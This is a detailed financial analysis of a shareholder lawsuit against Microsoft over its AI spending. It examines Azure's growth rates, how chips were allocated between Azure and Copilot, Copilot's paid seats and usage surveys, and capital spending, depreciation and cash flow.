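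By April Weiss was more positive about Copilot. He called the latest sales figures "super impressive" and "way ahead of most people's expectations". Analysts tend to be polite on these calls, and in January he had praised a "spectacular result" just before asking why the shares were falling. Still, his comment about expectations suggests that investors had become quite pessimistic about Copilot by the spring and that Microsoft then did better than they had feared.

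On the first trading day after the fund sued, 53 of the 56 analysts who covered Microsoft still recommended buying the shares and the other three recommended holding them, according to Nayar (2026), in *MSFT Stock Rises Despite Shareholder Lawsuit Over AI Spending, Cloud Slowdown*. On average they expected the price to reach about $561 within a year, a gain of nearly 40%. Analysts at banks and brokers seldom recommend selling a large company's shares, so these ratings are weak evidence that they approved of Microsoft's strategy. They may have thought only that the shares had fallen too far. The shares rose 9% after the July results, according to SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft's stock rises 9% on strong Azure revenue growth* (2026).

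### Where the three accounts part

The fund, Microsoft and Melius all accept that Azure and Copilot compete for the same scarce chips, and that Azure would have grown faster with more of them.

Microsoft and Melius disagree about whether this is a weakness. Nadella argues that a company that can use a chip in several profitable businesses is stronger than one that can only rent it out. That is persuasive if Copilot earns enough to justify the chips it uses. Melius doubted that it would, expecting Microsoft to have to keep spending just to stop Copilot from falling further behind. The results since February have so far favoured Microsoft.

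Better results can't settle the fund's dispute with Microsoft in the same way, because that dispute is about what investors knew in 2025. A company can be honest about a bad strategy or mislead people about one that later succeeds.

The fund cites the Melius note as part of the bad news that reached investors after January, but half of what Melius wrote was already public. Hood had said in October that Copilot took priority over Azure and that Azure was losing revenue as a result. The other half concerned Copilot's "woes", which the *Wall Street Journal* had reported only eight days before the note, after months in which Microsoft's executives described record adoption. If Microsoft did mislead its shareholders, it more likely did so about how well Copilot was doing than about the chip shortage.

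## Did Azure's growth level off, and what held it back?

Azure's growth rate stayed at 39% or 40% for four quarters, from June 2025 to March 2026, so it's fair to say it levelled off. It then rose to 43% in the June 2026 quarter and 48% in the September quarter. Microsoft published both figures after the fund sued.

The fund makes a stronger claim, that growth "slowed suddenly" in the December 2025 quarter. The slowdown it refers to was one percentage point.

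### The growth figures

Microsoft publishes Azure's growth each quarter both as reported and in constant currency. The revenue figures below come from the company's filing of 2 September 2026, except for the September 2026 quarter, whose figure Microsoft first gave with its October results. All the revenue figures use the narrower definition of Azure, and the last column is calculated from them.

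| Quarter | Growth as reported | Growth in constant currency | Azure revenue | Rise on the previous quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 33% | 35% | $18.5 billion | 6.9% |
| June 2025 | 39% | 39% | $20.7 billion | 11.7% |
| September 2025 | 40% | 39% | $22.4 billion | 8.1% |
| December 2025 | 39% | 38% | $24.1 billion | 7.8% |
| March 2026 | 40% | 39% | $26.0 billion | 7.8% |
| June 2026 | 43% | 43% | $29.4 billion | 13.1% |
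| September 2026 | 48% | 48% | $33.2 billion | 12.8% |

The 48% figure also uses the narrower definition. Microsoft says Azure grew 42% under that definition in the June 2026 quarter, not 43%, so growth rose by six points between the last two quarters.

Microsoft reported Azure growth of 33% on the evening before the class period began and 39% on the evening it ended. Exchange rates account for part of the increase. A strong dollar lowered the March 2025 figure by two points, and a weaker one raised the December figure by one. In constant currency, growth rose from 35% to 38%.

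A business growing at a steady rate also adds more revenue each quarter. Azure took in $6.4 billion more in the September 2025 quarter than a year earlier, and $6.8 billion more in the December quarter, even though its growth rate slipped.

The last column of the table gives the fund's argument a little more support. An annual growth rate reacts slowly because it covers the previous twelve months. Azure's revenue jumped 11.7% in the June 2025 quarter, and that jump stayed in the annual rate until the following spring. Meanwhile, revenue was rising by only about 8% a quarter, which would produce annual growth of about 36% if it lasted a full year. Someone watching the quarterly changes could reasonably have worried that 39% would not last.

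But Azure may do better in June quarters, since both of those in the table were strong. It is safer to compare each quarter's rise with the rise in the same quarter a year earlier. Revenue rose 7.8% in the December 2025 quarter, slightly less than the 8.2% rise in the December 2024 quarter. The clearest change came in the September 2026 quarter, when revenue rose 12.8%, compared with 8.1% a year earlier.

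On the January call, Hood warned that growth can vary from quarter to quarter, depending on when new capacity comes online and on the mix of contracts, some of which put more revenue into a single quarter, according to Microsoft's transcript. That is another reason not to read much into a one-point change.

### Was 39% a miss?

The fund says Azure's growth in the December 2025 quarter fell short of analysts' expectations, but Reuters reported that it met their forecasts. The accounts probably differ because "expectations" can mean several things.

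Azure grew 38% in constant currency, one point above Microsoft's own forecast of 37%, and Hood called the result "slightly ahead of expectations". Reuters instead compared analysts' published forecasts with the 39% growth figure, which includes currency effects.

Investors may have hoped for more than either. Keith Weiss of Morgan Stanley told Hood that "maybe Azure is growing a little bit slower than we expected". He was trying to explain why the shares were falling in after-hours trading, and he did not give a number.

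Such hopes would have been reasonable, because Microsoft tends to forecast cautiously. Azure grew 39% in the March 2026 quarter, against a forecast of 37% to 38%, and 48% in the September 2026 quarter, against a forecast of 44% to 45%. An investor who routinely added two points to Microsoft's forecast would have expected 39% in constant currency in the December quarter and been disappointed by 38%. Few people publish such expectations, so the fund would struggle to prove what they were.

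Currency effects can also change whether the same result appears to meet a forecast. If an analyst's forecast of 39% included currency effects, comparing it with the constant-currency result of 38% would make it look as though Azure had missed the forecast when it hadn't.

Exchange rates also helped less than Microsoft had expected. Hood said the shortfall was slight but particularly affected the business segment that contained Azure. An analyst could therefore have predicted Azure's underlying growth correctly but still forecast a reported rate that was slightly too high. Because of rounding, people could also have disagreed about whether Azure met a forecast. A forecast of 39.4%, for example, would count as met if rounded to 39% and as narrowly missed if not.

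The Reuters account of published forecasts is better supported than the fund's, which is closer to what some investors had hoped for.

### What the missing chips cost Azure

Azure came last in line for chips. Hood said in January that its growth rate "would have been over 40" percent if Microsoft had given Azure all the GPUs that came online between July and December 2025.

This sounds like a large concession, but the sum of money could be small. Azure's revenue in the December 2024 quarter was $17.34 billion on the narrower definition. Growth of exactly 40% would have taken it to:

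17.34 × 1.40 ≈ $24.27 billion

Azure's actual revenue was $24.13 billion, so the difference is about $0.14 billion.

Hood did not say whether her figure included currency effects. If she meant constant currency, Azure would have needed two more points of growth, from 38% to 40%:

17.34 × 0.02 ≈ $0.35 billion

Reaching 40% growth would therefore have taken another $140 million to $350 million in revenue, or roughly 0.6% to 1.4% of Azure's total for the quarter. These are minimum figures, because "over 40" has no upper limit. If Hood had 45% in mind, with currency effects included, the missing revenue would be about $1 billion. She did not show how she reached her answer, and she had an obvious interest in presenting Azure's growth rate as Microsoft's choice.

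Her example assumes that customers were ready to rent all of those GPUs straight away, which is plausible since demand exceeded supply. It also assumes that the chips were in places where Azure's customers could use them, with enough ordinary processors and storage alongside.

The estimate understates the lasting effect because of timing. A GPU that Microsoft switched on in mid-December could earn only about two weeks of revenue before the quarter ended, but thirteen weeks of revenue in the next quarter. The same decision would then have cost Azure more, even if Microsoft had diverted no further chips.

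Hood's example also covers only the GPUs from those six months. Copilot and Microsoft's researchers were already using older chips, which Azure could have rented out too. Sharing the pool therefore held Azure back more than her example suggests.

However, Hood's example leaves out what Microsoft would have lost. Copilot's growth would have had to fit on the older machines, and researchers would have received no new GPUs. To work out whether Microsoft as a whole gave up money, one would have to subtract Copilot's lost sales and estimate the value of the delayed research, but Hood did neither. She also combined Copilot and research in one figure, which doesn't show how much of the effect came from Copilot alone.

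Hood named GitHub Copilot among the products that came ahead of Azure. But Microsoft still counted GitHub Copilot and Security Copilot as part of Azure at the time, so chips that went to them could raise the Azure growth rate that investors were watching. Microsoft 365 Copilot is a better example of the diversion the fund describes, because its revenue was counted outside Azure.

### Did Copilot starve Azure?

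Hood's remarks confirm part of the fund's theory. Copilot and research used capacity that Azure could have sold, which slowed Azure's growth. But "starved" is too strong a word for a business whose quarterly revenue rose by $1.7 billion between September and December 2025.

The *Wall Street Journal*'s report that Microsoft rationed server time for its own model-training teams also complicates the theory. In that case Microsoft was taking capacity from its own work and giving it to Azure, the reverse of what the fund alleges.

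Hood told analysts in January that Microsoft was increasing researchers' share of its computing capacity. This does not necessarily contradict the *Journal*. A research team can get more computing power than it had the year before and still get much less than it asks for. "Research" can also mean anything from training a large model to improving a feature in Excel, and Microsoft may have treated some teams better than others.

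The conflict has continued. Herrera wrote in *Microsoft’s cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending* (October 2026) that Microsoft had strained to bring capacity online and to balance its partners' needs against those of its own models.

Copilot and Azure both grew faster in 2026, which is a better test of whether Copilot's growth was the main thing holding Azure back. Copilot gained about five million paid seats in the March quarter and about ten million in the June quarter, while Azure's constant-currency growth rose from 38% to 39% and then to 43%. If Copilot had been the main constraint, Azure's growth should have slowed as Copilot added more users.

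This suggests that Microsoft's total computing capacity mattered more than how the company divided it. But Azure might have grown even faster if it had also received Copilot's share of the new machines.

Copilot also came to need less computing power per task. In July, Nadella said Microsoft's machines could handle four times as much Copilot work as at the start of the year, according to Microsoft's transcript. He also said conversations per user had nearly doubled in a year. Paid seats had doubled since January. Twice as many users each having twice as many conversations would create four times the work, which machines four times as productive could do with about the same number of chips.

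That calculation is rough, because the periods don't match exactly and an AI agent that spends an hour on a report uses far more computing power than a short chat. Still, it shows how Copilot could grow quickly without taking a matching number of chips from Azure.

The evidence fits a more modest version of the fund's claim. Microsoft was short of capacity, and the way it allocated what it had reduced Azure's growth somewhat. How much of that reduction was due to Copilot is unknown, and nothing Hood said in January suggests that Copilot was the main reason for the one-point dip. Microsoft had also been giving its own products priority in the September quarter, when Azure grew 40%.

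### Why growth sped up in 2026

Microsoft had more cloud capacity to sell. It added nearly a gigawatt of data-centre capacity in the December 2025 quarter and another gigawatt in each of the next two quarters. In the year to June 2026 it opened 88 data centres, 31 of them in the final quarter.

Microsoft also brought new equipment into use faster. In April Nadella said the company had cut the time between a GPU's delivery and its first use by nearly 20% in its biggest regions since the start of the year. In July he said the reduction over the financial year was nearly 50%. A large data centre in Wisconsin, part of a group that Microsoft calls Fairwater, opened in April, six weeks ahead of schedule, according to Microsoft's transcript.

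Opening a data centre six weeks earlier can greatly increase the revenue it adds in a thirteen-week quarter. Suppose a new data centre can earn $10 million a week. If it opens with seven weeks left, it adds $70 million to the quarter's revenue. If it opens six weeks earlier, it adds $130 million with the same number of chips and customers.

Hood said Azure beat Microsoft's forecast in the March 2026 quarter because capacity arrived earlier in the quarter and customers could use more of both its AI and its other services. For the June quarter, she also credited engineers with getting more work out of existing machines, and Microsoft could sell that added capacity immediately to waiting customers.

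There is less evidence that Microsoft changed its priorities to help Azure. In April Hood still described the same balance between Azure, Microsoft's own products and research. She may have changed that balance without announcing it, but the new capacity and efficiency gains can explain faster growth without such a change.

More capacity raises revenue only if customers want it, and demand from the biggest AI companies was high. Analysts at the investment bank Stifel estimated that OpenAI accounted for about half of Azure's growth in the year to June 2026, according to The Next Web.

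Demand from other customers was growing too. In July Nadella said revenue from Foundry, the Azure service for building AI applications, had more than doubled in a year. Revenue from PostgreSQL, a widely used database that Azure hosts, was up 55%. Some of the database growth also comes from AI, since agents need to store and look up information, but databases mostly require ordinary processors and storage rather than scarce GPUs.

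Azure's growth before the lawsuit came from both AI and other services. Microsoft said AI services contributed 16 of the 33 percentage points of growth in the March 2025 quarter. For the March 2026 quarter, it credited "continued growth across all workloads" and did not give AI's share.

The acceleration surprised analysts. They had expected growth of about 40% in constant currency for the June 2026 quarter, three points less than Azure achieved, according to Rivkin's *Microsoft Corporation (MSFT:NASDAQ)* (2026). For the September quarter, Wheatley's *Microsoft's stock rises on solid earnings and revenue beat* (2026) reported that they expected revenue of $32.32 billion. That forecast implied growth of about 44%, but Azure's actual revenue was $33.17 billion.

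### Amazon and Google

Like Azure, other large cloud businesses were growing quickly in 2026. The table compares the June 2026 sales figures that Reuters gave for the three companies with their sales in the June 2025 quarter, which were $30.9 billion for Amazon and $13.6 billion for Google.

| Cloud business | Revenue, June 2026 quarter | Growth over a year | Revenue added over a year |
|---|---|---|---|
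| Amazon | $42.2 billion | 37% | $11.3 billion |
| Azure | $29.4 billion | 42% | $8.7 billion |
| Google | $24.8 billion | 82% | $11.2 billion |

Azure grew by a higher percentage than Amazon's cloud business but added less revenue. Google's cloud business grew by a higher percentage than Azure and added $2.5 billion more revenue. Starting from a smaller base can make percentage growth higher, but it cannot explain Google's larger dollar increase. The comparison is inexact because Google's figure includes its office software, Google Workspace, while Microsoft reports its office software separately.

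It is hard to credit Azure's acceleration mainly to anything Microsoft did, because these figures show that customers were spending much more on cloud computing across the industry. Some customers who could not get enough capacity from Microsoft may also have gone to Google or Amazon. Brad Zelnick of Deutsche Bank asked Hood about this in October 2025, but she did not answer, and the sales totals do not show which customers moved or why.

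### Microsoft's forecasts

In July 2026 Microsoft forecast that Azure would grow by about 45% in constant currency in the September quarter. This lifted the forecast for its whole cloud segment above analysts' expectations, according to S&P Global (2026). Microsoft lowered the Azure forecast to between 44% and 45% in September, but only because it had narrowed the definition of Azure.

EconoTimes' *Microsoft Posts 19% Revenue Growth as Azure Expands 48%* (2026) compared Azure's growth with the original 45% forecast. Azure beat the adjusted forecast by three or four points, slightly better than that comparison suggests.

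Microsoft also said in July that it expected Azure's growth to accelerate in the six months to December 2026, the first half of its financial year, according to Futurum Group's *Microsoft Q4 FY 2026*.

Azure would need revenue of about $35.7 billion in the December 2026 quarter to grow 48% year over year again. That would be a rise of 7.7% from the September quarter, almost the same as the 7.8% rise a year earlier, in the quarter that set off the lawsuit.

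## How widely was Copilot bought and used?

Microsoft used chips for Copilot that Azure could have rented out, and justified this by saying that customers were buying and using more Copilot. By January 2026, Microsoft 365 Copilot had 15 million paid seats, about 3.3% of the company's business subscriptions, though investors had heard much bigger numbers for months before that.

### How four different figures can all be true

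Nadella gave three of the figures on the call of 29 October 2025, according to Microsoft's transcript. The fourth came three months later.

| Figure | What Microsoft counted | What the figure leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| 900 million | Monthly users of any AI feature in Microsoft's products | Whether they paid, or chose to use the feature |
| 150 million | Monthly users of all Microsoft's Copilots, including those for coding, security, health and consumers | How many used the workplace version, and how often |
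| Over 90% of the Fortune 500 | Large US companies using Microsoft 365 Copilot | How many of their employees had it |
| 15 million | Paid seats of Microsoft 365 Copilot | Whether anyone used the seats |

Foley (2026) pointed out in *Microsoft Claims 15 Million Paid M365 Copilot Seats* that the seat count also excludes consumer subscriptions and office workers who use the free Copilot Chat.

To see how the figures fit together on a smaller scale, suppose ten companies have 1,000 Microsoft 365 subscriptions each, or 10,000 in all. Nine companies buy Copilot. Eight of them take ten seats each as a trial and the ninth takes 250, for a total of 330. Another 3,000 people use a free version of Copilot at least once a month. All 10,000 employees come across some AI feature at work, such as an automatic summary in Word, and so do 10,000 people who use Microsoft's products at home.

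Microsoft could then truthfully report that 90% of the companies used Copilot, 3,330 people used some version of it, and 20,000 people used its AI features. Only 3.3% of the subscriptions would have a paid seat. Except for the number of companies, the figures in this example are Microsoft's divided by 45,000.

The 3.3% figure slightly understates Copilot's uptake among likely users, because some of the 450 million subscriptions belong to people who wouldn't want an office assistant. Hood said that subscriptions were growing mainly among small businesses and frontline workers, such as shop staff and nurses. If a third of the subscriptions belonged to people with little use for Copilot, its share of the rest would have been about 5%.

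Microsoft's later figures give a rough idea of how few seats it was selling when the class period began. Copilot gained about five million seats in the March 2026 quarter. According to Microsoft's transcript, that was an increase of 250% on the number added in the same quarter of 2025, or three and a half times as many:

5 ÷ 3.5 ≈ 1.4

Microsoft therefore added roughly 1.4 million Copilot seats worldwide in the March 2025 quarter, when it had more than 430 million business subscriptions. Nadella reported a record number of returning Copilot customers for that quarter, but the product's sales were very small.

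### What surveys and analysts found

Much of the outside evidence about Copilot comes from *Microsoft's pivotal AI product is running into big problems* (Herrera, 2026), the *Wall Street Journal* report of 3 February that the fund relies on. It drew on a survey by Recon Analytics, a market research firm, of more than 150,000 people in the United States. Between July 2025 and late January 2026, the share of Copilot subscribers who used it as their main AI tool fell from 18.8% to 11.5%. Over the same period, the share of paying users who preferred Google's Gemini rose from 12.8% to 15.7%. People who had left Copilot said they had found better quality elsewhere, and some complained about its usage limits.

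Almost the whole fall took place within the class period, which helps the fund's case. But it isn't entirely clear whose answers the percentages describe. The *Journal* refers to "Copilot subscribers" in one case and "paid users" in the other. If Recon measured both shares among everyone who pays for an AI assistant, Copilot could have lost share while gaining users. For example, if 188 of 1,000 paying users mainly used Copilot, and six months later 230 of 2,000 did, its share would have fallen from 18.8% to 11.5% even though 42 more people mainly used it.

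The survey also covered only the United States, and people often use more than one AI tool. A VentureBeat article about Recon's work described large swings in AI assistants' shares because users can switch easily. Comparing two dates can therefore make a temporary dip look like a trend.

Recon also found that workers who had subscriptions to Copilot, ChatGPT and Gemini chose Copilot less often than the other two. They could all have used Copilot at no extra cost, so its price and availability can't explain the result.

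In the summer of 2026, Copilot was still losing slightly more users to rivals than it gained from them. Recon Analytics looked at 5,751 people who had changed their main AI tool between June and September. ChatGPT had a net gain equal to about 8% of this group and Claude had one of about 4%, while Copilot had a net loss of about 2%, or some 115 people. These figures leave out anyone choosing an AI tool for the first time, so they can't show whether Copilot's total number of users rose or fell.

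Analysts at the bank Citi found that some companies were using only about 10% of the Copilot seats they paid for, according to the *Journal*. "Some companies" could mean a few or hundreds, so the finding can't be applied to all 15 million seats. Spataro disputed it, saying that daily use of Microsoft 365 Copilot had grown tenfold in a year, but he would not give the newspaper specific figures. Microsoft could answer Citi by publishing the number of paid seats in regular use, but it has not done so.

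A Microsoft spokesperson also disagreed with the *Journal*'s report. In a statement quoted in TechFinitive's *Microsoft is pushing Copilot AI hard; figures suggest users are less convinced*, the spokesperson said Microsoft had more than twice as many paid seats as "some of our closest competitors", without naming them.

The fund's own evidence of falling market share is weaker than Recon's. The complaint cites First Page Sage, a marketing company, which put Copilot's share among leading AI chatbots at 14.3% in June 2025 and 8.7% in June 2026, a drop from second place to fourth. The fund does not explain how First Page Sage measured share. The June 2026 figure also came more than four months after the class period, so some or all of the decline may have happened too late to support the claim that executives were hiding it.

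A general chatbot ranking is also weak evidence of workplace software sales. SSRS (2026), a research firm that surveys a randomly recruited panel of Americans, found in February that 36% had used ChatGPT in the past week, 26% Gemini and 14% Copilot. Third place is a poor result for a company whose software is on so many computers, but this is a single survey and it covers personal use as well as work.

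### Confusion over the product, and a reorganisation

The *Journal* traced many of the complaints to the number of Copilots, which did not always work well together. Some employees blamed a divide between the teams that built the workplace versions and the consumer team under Mustafa Suleyman, whom Microsoft hired in 2024 to run its consumer AI products and build its own models. Microsoft at one point offered more than a dozen Copilots, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Oreskovic (2026).

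Spataro told the *Journal* that Microsoft deliberately kept the workplace and consumer versions apart so that people could separate their work from their personal information. The fund leaves this out of its long extract from the article. It also omits the newspaper's statement that Microsoft had resolved the fault Nadella described in his frustrated email to Jha, although the newspaper added in the same sentence that users still had similar difficulties.

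Six weeks later, on 17 March, Microsoft put the consumer and workplace versions of Copilot under one leader. Jacob Andreou, a former Snap executive who had joined Microsoft's AI division the year before, took charge of both, while Suleyman moved to developing AI models, according to The Star's *Microsoft rejigs Copilot teams, freeing up AI chief for superintelligence push* (2026). GeekWire called the change a new attempt to gain traction as AI moved from chatbots to agents that carry out tasks. The *Journal* covered it that day under the headline *Microsoft Seeks More Coherence in AI Efforts With Copilot Reorganization*. The fund says this article showed that Microsoft was responding partly to the problems the *Journal* had reported in February.

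The reorganisation in March 2026 does not prove that executives knew of serious trouble in 2025, since technology companies often reshuffle their teams and the rise of agents gave Microsoft another reason to do so. A message from Suleyman to employees, which the fund does not quote, is better evidence. He wrote that he had been working with other leaders "in the background for a while now" on a plan to unify Copilot, according to Microsoft's *Announcing Copilot leadership update* (2026). This shows that senior executives had seen a need to bring the versions together some time before March. If their emails show that those discussions took place in the autumn of 2025, the fund could compare them with what Nadella was telling investors at the time.

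### Did Microsoft's own model rank below its rivals?

Because the *Journal* named neither the model nor the tests, nobody can check the fund's claim about Microsoft's leading model against a public ranking.

The claim is still plausible. Most leading AI companies already had reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering and tend to do well on difficult tests. Microsoft did not announce its first, MAI Thinking 1, until the June 2026 quarter. Scott Guthrie, who runs Microsoft's cloud and AI group, told the *Journal* that Suleyman's team was formed only in 2024 and had lacked computing power until recently because data centres take so long to build.

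Jha had told investors in December 2025 that Microsoft was "not beholden to a model", and Copilot ran mainly on other companies' models. A low ranking for Microsoft's own model therefore mattered more for Microsoft's costs and its dependence on those companies than for Copilot's users. An investor might well have wanted to know about the ranking, but it does not explain why customers were slow to buy Copilot.

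Microsoft has since released a wide range of its own models, mostly for specific jobs. According to Microsoft's transcript, Nadella said in July that MAI-Code-1-Flash matched OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on the most common Excel tasks at much lower cost, and that an image model had cut PowerPoint's GPU costs by up to 84%. Microsoft made these comparisons itself, on tasks it chose.

Nadella said in October that Microsoft aimed to match leading general-purpose models within three to six months of their release, while spending far less on training. According to the *Q1 FY2027 Earnings Call Transcript*, Microsoft had also finished the first stage of training a new model, MAI-Base-2, which he said outperformed the other open-weight models (those anyone can download and run) that the company had tested. That comparison leaves out the closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic that Copilot also uses. Microsoft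 plans to build its next reasoning and coding models on MAI-Base-2.

### Copilot since January 2026

Microsoft updated its seat count in April and July but not in October.

| Results published | Paid seats | Share of business subscriptions | Nadella's description of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | 15 million | 3.3% | Daily users up tenfold in a year |
| April 2026 | Over 20 million | About 4.4% | Queries per user up nearly 20% in a quarter |
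| July 2026 | Over 30 million | About 6.5% | Conversations per user nearly doubled in a year |
| October 2026 | No new figure | Unknown | Daily users up nearly 50% in a quarter |

The April and July percentages are estimates because in those months Microsoft gave only a growth rate for its business subscriptions. By October it had 470 million business subscriptions, according to *Microsoft Cloud Powers FY27 Q1 Results* (Redmond, 2026).

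Criticism of Copilot's sales has quickly become outdated. On 7 July, *Microsoft pushed Copilot everywhere, but barely anyone bought it* (Vivek, 2026) reported that fewer than 4.5% of commercial customers paid for Copilot and that far fewer used it every week. The 4.5% figure is consistent with the April seat count, but three weeks after the article appeared, Microsoft announced ten million more seats.

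Only a small share of business users had paid for Copilot by January 2026, as the fund says, but that share was growing even during the class period. Microsoft added more seats in the December 2025 quarter than in any earlier quarter, and over 160% more than it had added a year before. These sales do not support the fund's account of a worsening trend.

The fund's claim about lost market share is more plausible, and rising sales do not rule it out. The two sides' figures could both be accurate, because employers buy the seats, while Recon surveyed the people who use them. A bank might buy Copilot for 20,000 employees because it fits the bank's security rules, but many of those employees may still open ChatGPT first.

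Some very large orders contributed to the recent growth. Accenture had more than 740,000 seats by April, and NHS England is giving Copilot to 505,000 staff after a trial that it said saved an average of 43 minutes a day. Large customers often pay less than the list price of $30 a month. Directions on Microsoft (2026) said in April that discounts were now the norm and that many customers were getting 20% to 40% off, which would make the price $18 to $24.

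Since the spring, Microsoft has also sold Copilot as part of E7, a package that includes security software and tools for managing AI agents. The accounting firm EY has deployed E7 to 400,000 employees. If Microsoft counts E7 seats in its Copilot total, some of the new seats belong to customers who mainly wanted the other products.

Microsoft's figures show Copilot use rising, but almost all of them are growth rates without a starting number. A tenfold rise in daily use can start from 100,000 people or from two million. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Cloud Revenues Reach $54.5 Billion in FY26 Q3* (2026) similarly criticises the count of Copilot interactions recorded by Purview, Microsoft's compliance software, because many are automatic, such as Word summarising a document that someone has opened.

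The Purview figures are also inconsistent. In January, Nadella said the software had audited 24 billion Copilot interactions "this quarter", according to Microsoft's transcript. In April, he said it had audited 35 billion "to date". The January figure was probably also a running total. If it covered only the December quarter, at most 11 billion interactions would be left for the March quarter and all the time before October 2025 combined, so use would have fallen by more than half in the March quarter.

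In July Nadella said weekly engagement with Copilot was on a par with Outlook and Teams, but he did not define engagement. He also said that customers who reached "high usage", with more than 80% of their users active each month, were doing so in days instead of months. He did not say how many customers had reached that level, so it is unclear whether the half-empty accounts Citi described are still common.

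In October, as Millward noted, Microsoft reported growth in Copilot but gave no new user total. This was a return to its practice throughout the class period, when it gave investors growth rates without a total. There is no sign that the number of seats fell. Hood said that growth in Copilot revenue had accelerated, and the number of customers with more than 50,000 seats was over eight times what it had been a year earlier.

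In September, Microsoft also extended usage billing from Cowork, the part of Copilot that carries out longer tasks, to other new features while keeping the monthly fee per seat, according to LeMagIT's *Microsoft unifie les capacités de Copilot et scinde son modèle tarifaire* (2026). It had planned to turn on usage billing by default for small and medium-sized businesses on 1 December, with an adjustable monthly limit for each user, but postponed the change after feedback from resellers.

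According to *Microsoft Starts Limiting Copilot Chat Usage For Users Without Paid Licenses* (Millward, 2026), in November Microsoft also began limiting what people without a paid seat can do in Copilot Chat. Microsoft doesn't publish the limits, which can change during the day, and customers' administrators can't adjust them. Some employers will probably buy seats just to avoid them.

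## Is the AI spending earning a return?

Microsoft could keep selling Copilot seats and renting out Azure and still lose money on its expansion if the machines cost more than they bring in. In January 2026, Keith Weiss of Morgan Stanley attributed investors' unease to "a concern on the ROI" (return on investment), according to Microsoft's transcript.

The spending has not hurt Microsoft's overall profit so far. Operating profit rose 21% in the year to June 2026, while revenue rose 18%. In the September quarter, operating profit rose 21% from a year earlier and revenue rose 19%, according to the company's results release. But Microsoft has yet to record much of the cost in its accounts, and a large part of the revenue meant to cover it depends on two AI developers, OpenAI and Anthropic.

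### How much Microsoft spends

Microsoft's capital spending rose 65%, from $88.2 billion in the year to June 2025 to about $145 billion in the year to June 2026. It was $20.0 billion in the September 2024 quarter and $34.9 billion in the September 2025 quarter, according to the trade publication Converge Digest.

| Quarter | Capital spending | Finance leases included in it | Free cash flow | Cloud gross margin |
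|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | $34.9 billion | $11.1 billion | $25.7 billion | 68% |
| December 2025 | $37.5 billion | $6.7 billion | $5.9 billion | 67% |
| March 2026 | $31.9 billion | $4.7 billion | $15.8 billion | 66% |
| June 2026 | $41 billion | $5.6 billion | $19.6 billion | 65% |

In the September 2026 quarter spending rose again, to $45.2 billion.

In April, Microsoft planned to spend $190 billion in calendar 2026, about $25 billion of it because of higher component prices, according to the company's transcript. Microsoft was also buying more equipment.

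In July Hood lowered the planned total to about $175 billion, but only because of an accounting change. Microsoft now assumes that its data centres and offices will last 25 years instead of 15. Its capital spending figure includes finance leases but not operating leases, and under US accounting rules a lease generally counts as a finance lease if it covers most of the building's useful life. A 15-year lease covers all of a 15-year life but only 60% of a 25-year one, so it would now usually be an operating lease. About $15 billion of commitments has dropped out of the total as a result, though Microsoft will still owe the rent.

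Microsoft still planned to spend $175 billion in 2026 when Herrera reported on the October results. It had spent about $118 billion in the first nine months, so it would need to spend another $57 billion in the December quarter. That looks difficult, since Hood expects some delayed capacity to arrive only in 2027.

Some press accounts have confused these figures. *Microsoft's Azure Grew 40%* (Ehsan, 2026) assigned the $175 billion to the year ending June 2027 and put the previous year's spending at $115.95 billion. The $175 billion is for calendar 2026, and the $115.95 billion includes only cash payments, not finance leases. Comparing the two makes it look as if spending will jump by half.

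### How the cost reaches profit

Microsoft spreads the price of a server over six years, so a $60,000 server adds $10,000 a year to its expenses. This yearly charge is called depreciation.

The September 2025 quarter makes a convenient example because about half the spending went on short-lived equipment, mostly GPUs and CPUs, and half on long-lived assets such as buildings. Suppose that the short-lived half lasts six years and the rest lasts 15, that Microsoft spreads the cost evenly, and that everything goes into use at once. Each half is $17.45 billion, so the yearly charges in billions of dollars are:

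17.45 ÷ 6 ≈ 2.9

17.45 ÷ 15 ≈ 1.2

That is $4.1 billion a year, or about $1 billion a quarter, so only 3% of the $34.9 billion would reduce profit in the first quarter.

But the depreciation charges accumulate. If Microsoft spent the same amount every quarter, by the end of two years it would be recording about $8 billion of depreciation a quarter, and those charges would continue even if it stopped buying equipment. Healthy profits in 2026 are therefore weak evidence of whether the money Microsoft spent that year will pay off.

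The mix has also shifted towards equipment that wears out sooner, which took about two thirds of the spending in each of the next three quarters. With that mix, the annual charge on the same $34.9 billion would be $4.7 billion. But the longer life for buildings would cut the charge on the long-lived half from $1.2 billion to $0.7 billion. Hood expected the longer life to have only a minimal effect on operating profit in its first year.

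The six-year life is also an estimate. If newer chips made the old ones uncompetitive after four years, the short-lived half would cost $4.4 billion a year instead of $2.9 billion.

Mark Moerdler of Bernstein raised a similar worry on the January call, noting that Microsoft was spreading the cost of servers over six years while the contracts in its backlog averaged only two and a half years. Hood replied that shorter contracts for office software pulled the average down. She said customers had already contracted for many of the GPUs for most of their useful life, and some of the largest customers had taken them for all of it. She had made the same point in October 2025, saying Microsoft bought short-lived equipment to match the length of customers' contracts, according to Millward.

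Hood added that margins on such contracts improve over time, because Microsoft learns to run the machines more efficiently while the customer keeps paying. This is a good answer to the worry about ageing chips if the customers can keep paying for six years.

### Margins and cash

Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing a service, including depreciation on the machines. The gross margin on Microsoft's cloud products as a whole fell by a percentage point each quarter in the year to June 2026. Hood attributed this to AI investment, growing use of AI products and Azure's rising share of sales, since Azure has a lower margin than the office software.

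A falling margin can still produce more profit if revenue grows fast enough. Cloud revenue was $49.1 billion in the September 2025 quarter and $59.3 billion in the June 2026 quarter. Multiplying each by its margin gives the gross profit, in billions of dollars:

49.1 × 0.68 ≈ 33.4

59.3 × 0.65 ≈ 38.5

Microsoft was therefore earning about $5 billion more a quarter from its cloud products, even after the extra depreciation. The margin was also one percentage point above the company's forecasts in both the March and June quarters. In April, Hood said the AI business had better margins than the cloud business had at a similar stage.

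Microsoft occasionally discloses its AI revenue. In April, Hood said it had reached an annual rate of more than $37 billion, up 123% in a year, but Microsoft did not say how much of that was profit.

The effect on cash is more worrying. Free cash flow is the cash a company's operations bring in, minus what it pays for property and equipment. It fell to $5.9 billion in the December 2025 quarter, the one that set off the lawsuit. By June it had recovered to $19.6 billion, still 23% less than a year earlier.

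Part of the December drop came from how Microsoft paid for its assets. Microsoft pays little cash on a finance lease until the rent falls due. It leased less in the December quarter than in the previous quarter, so its cash payments for property and equipment rose from $19.4 billion to $29.9 billion, although total capital spending rose only $2.6 billion.

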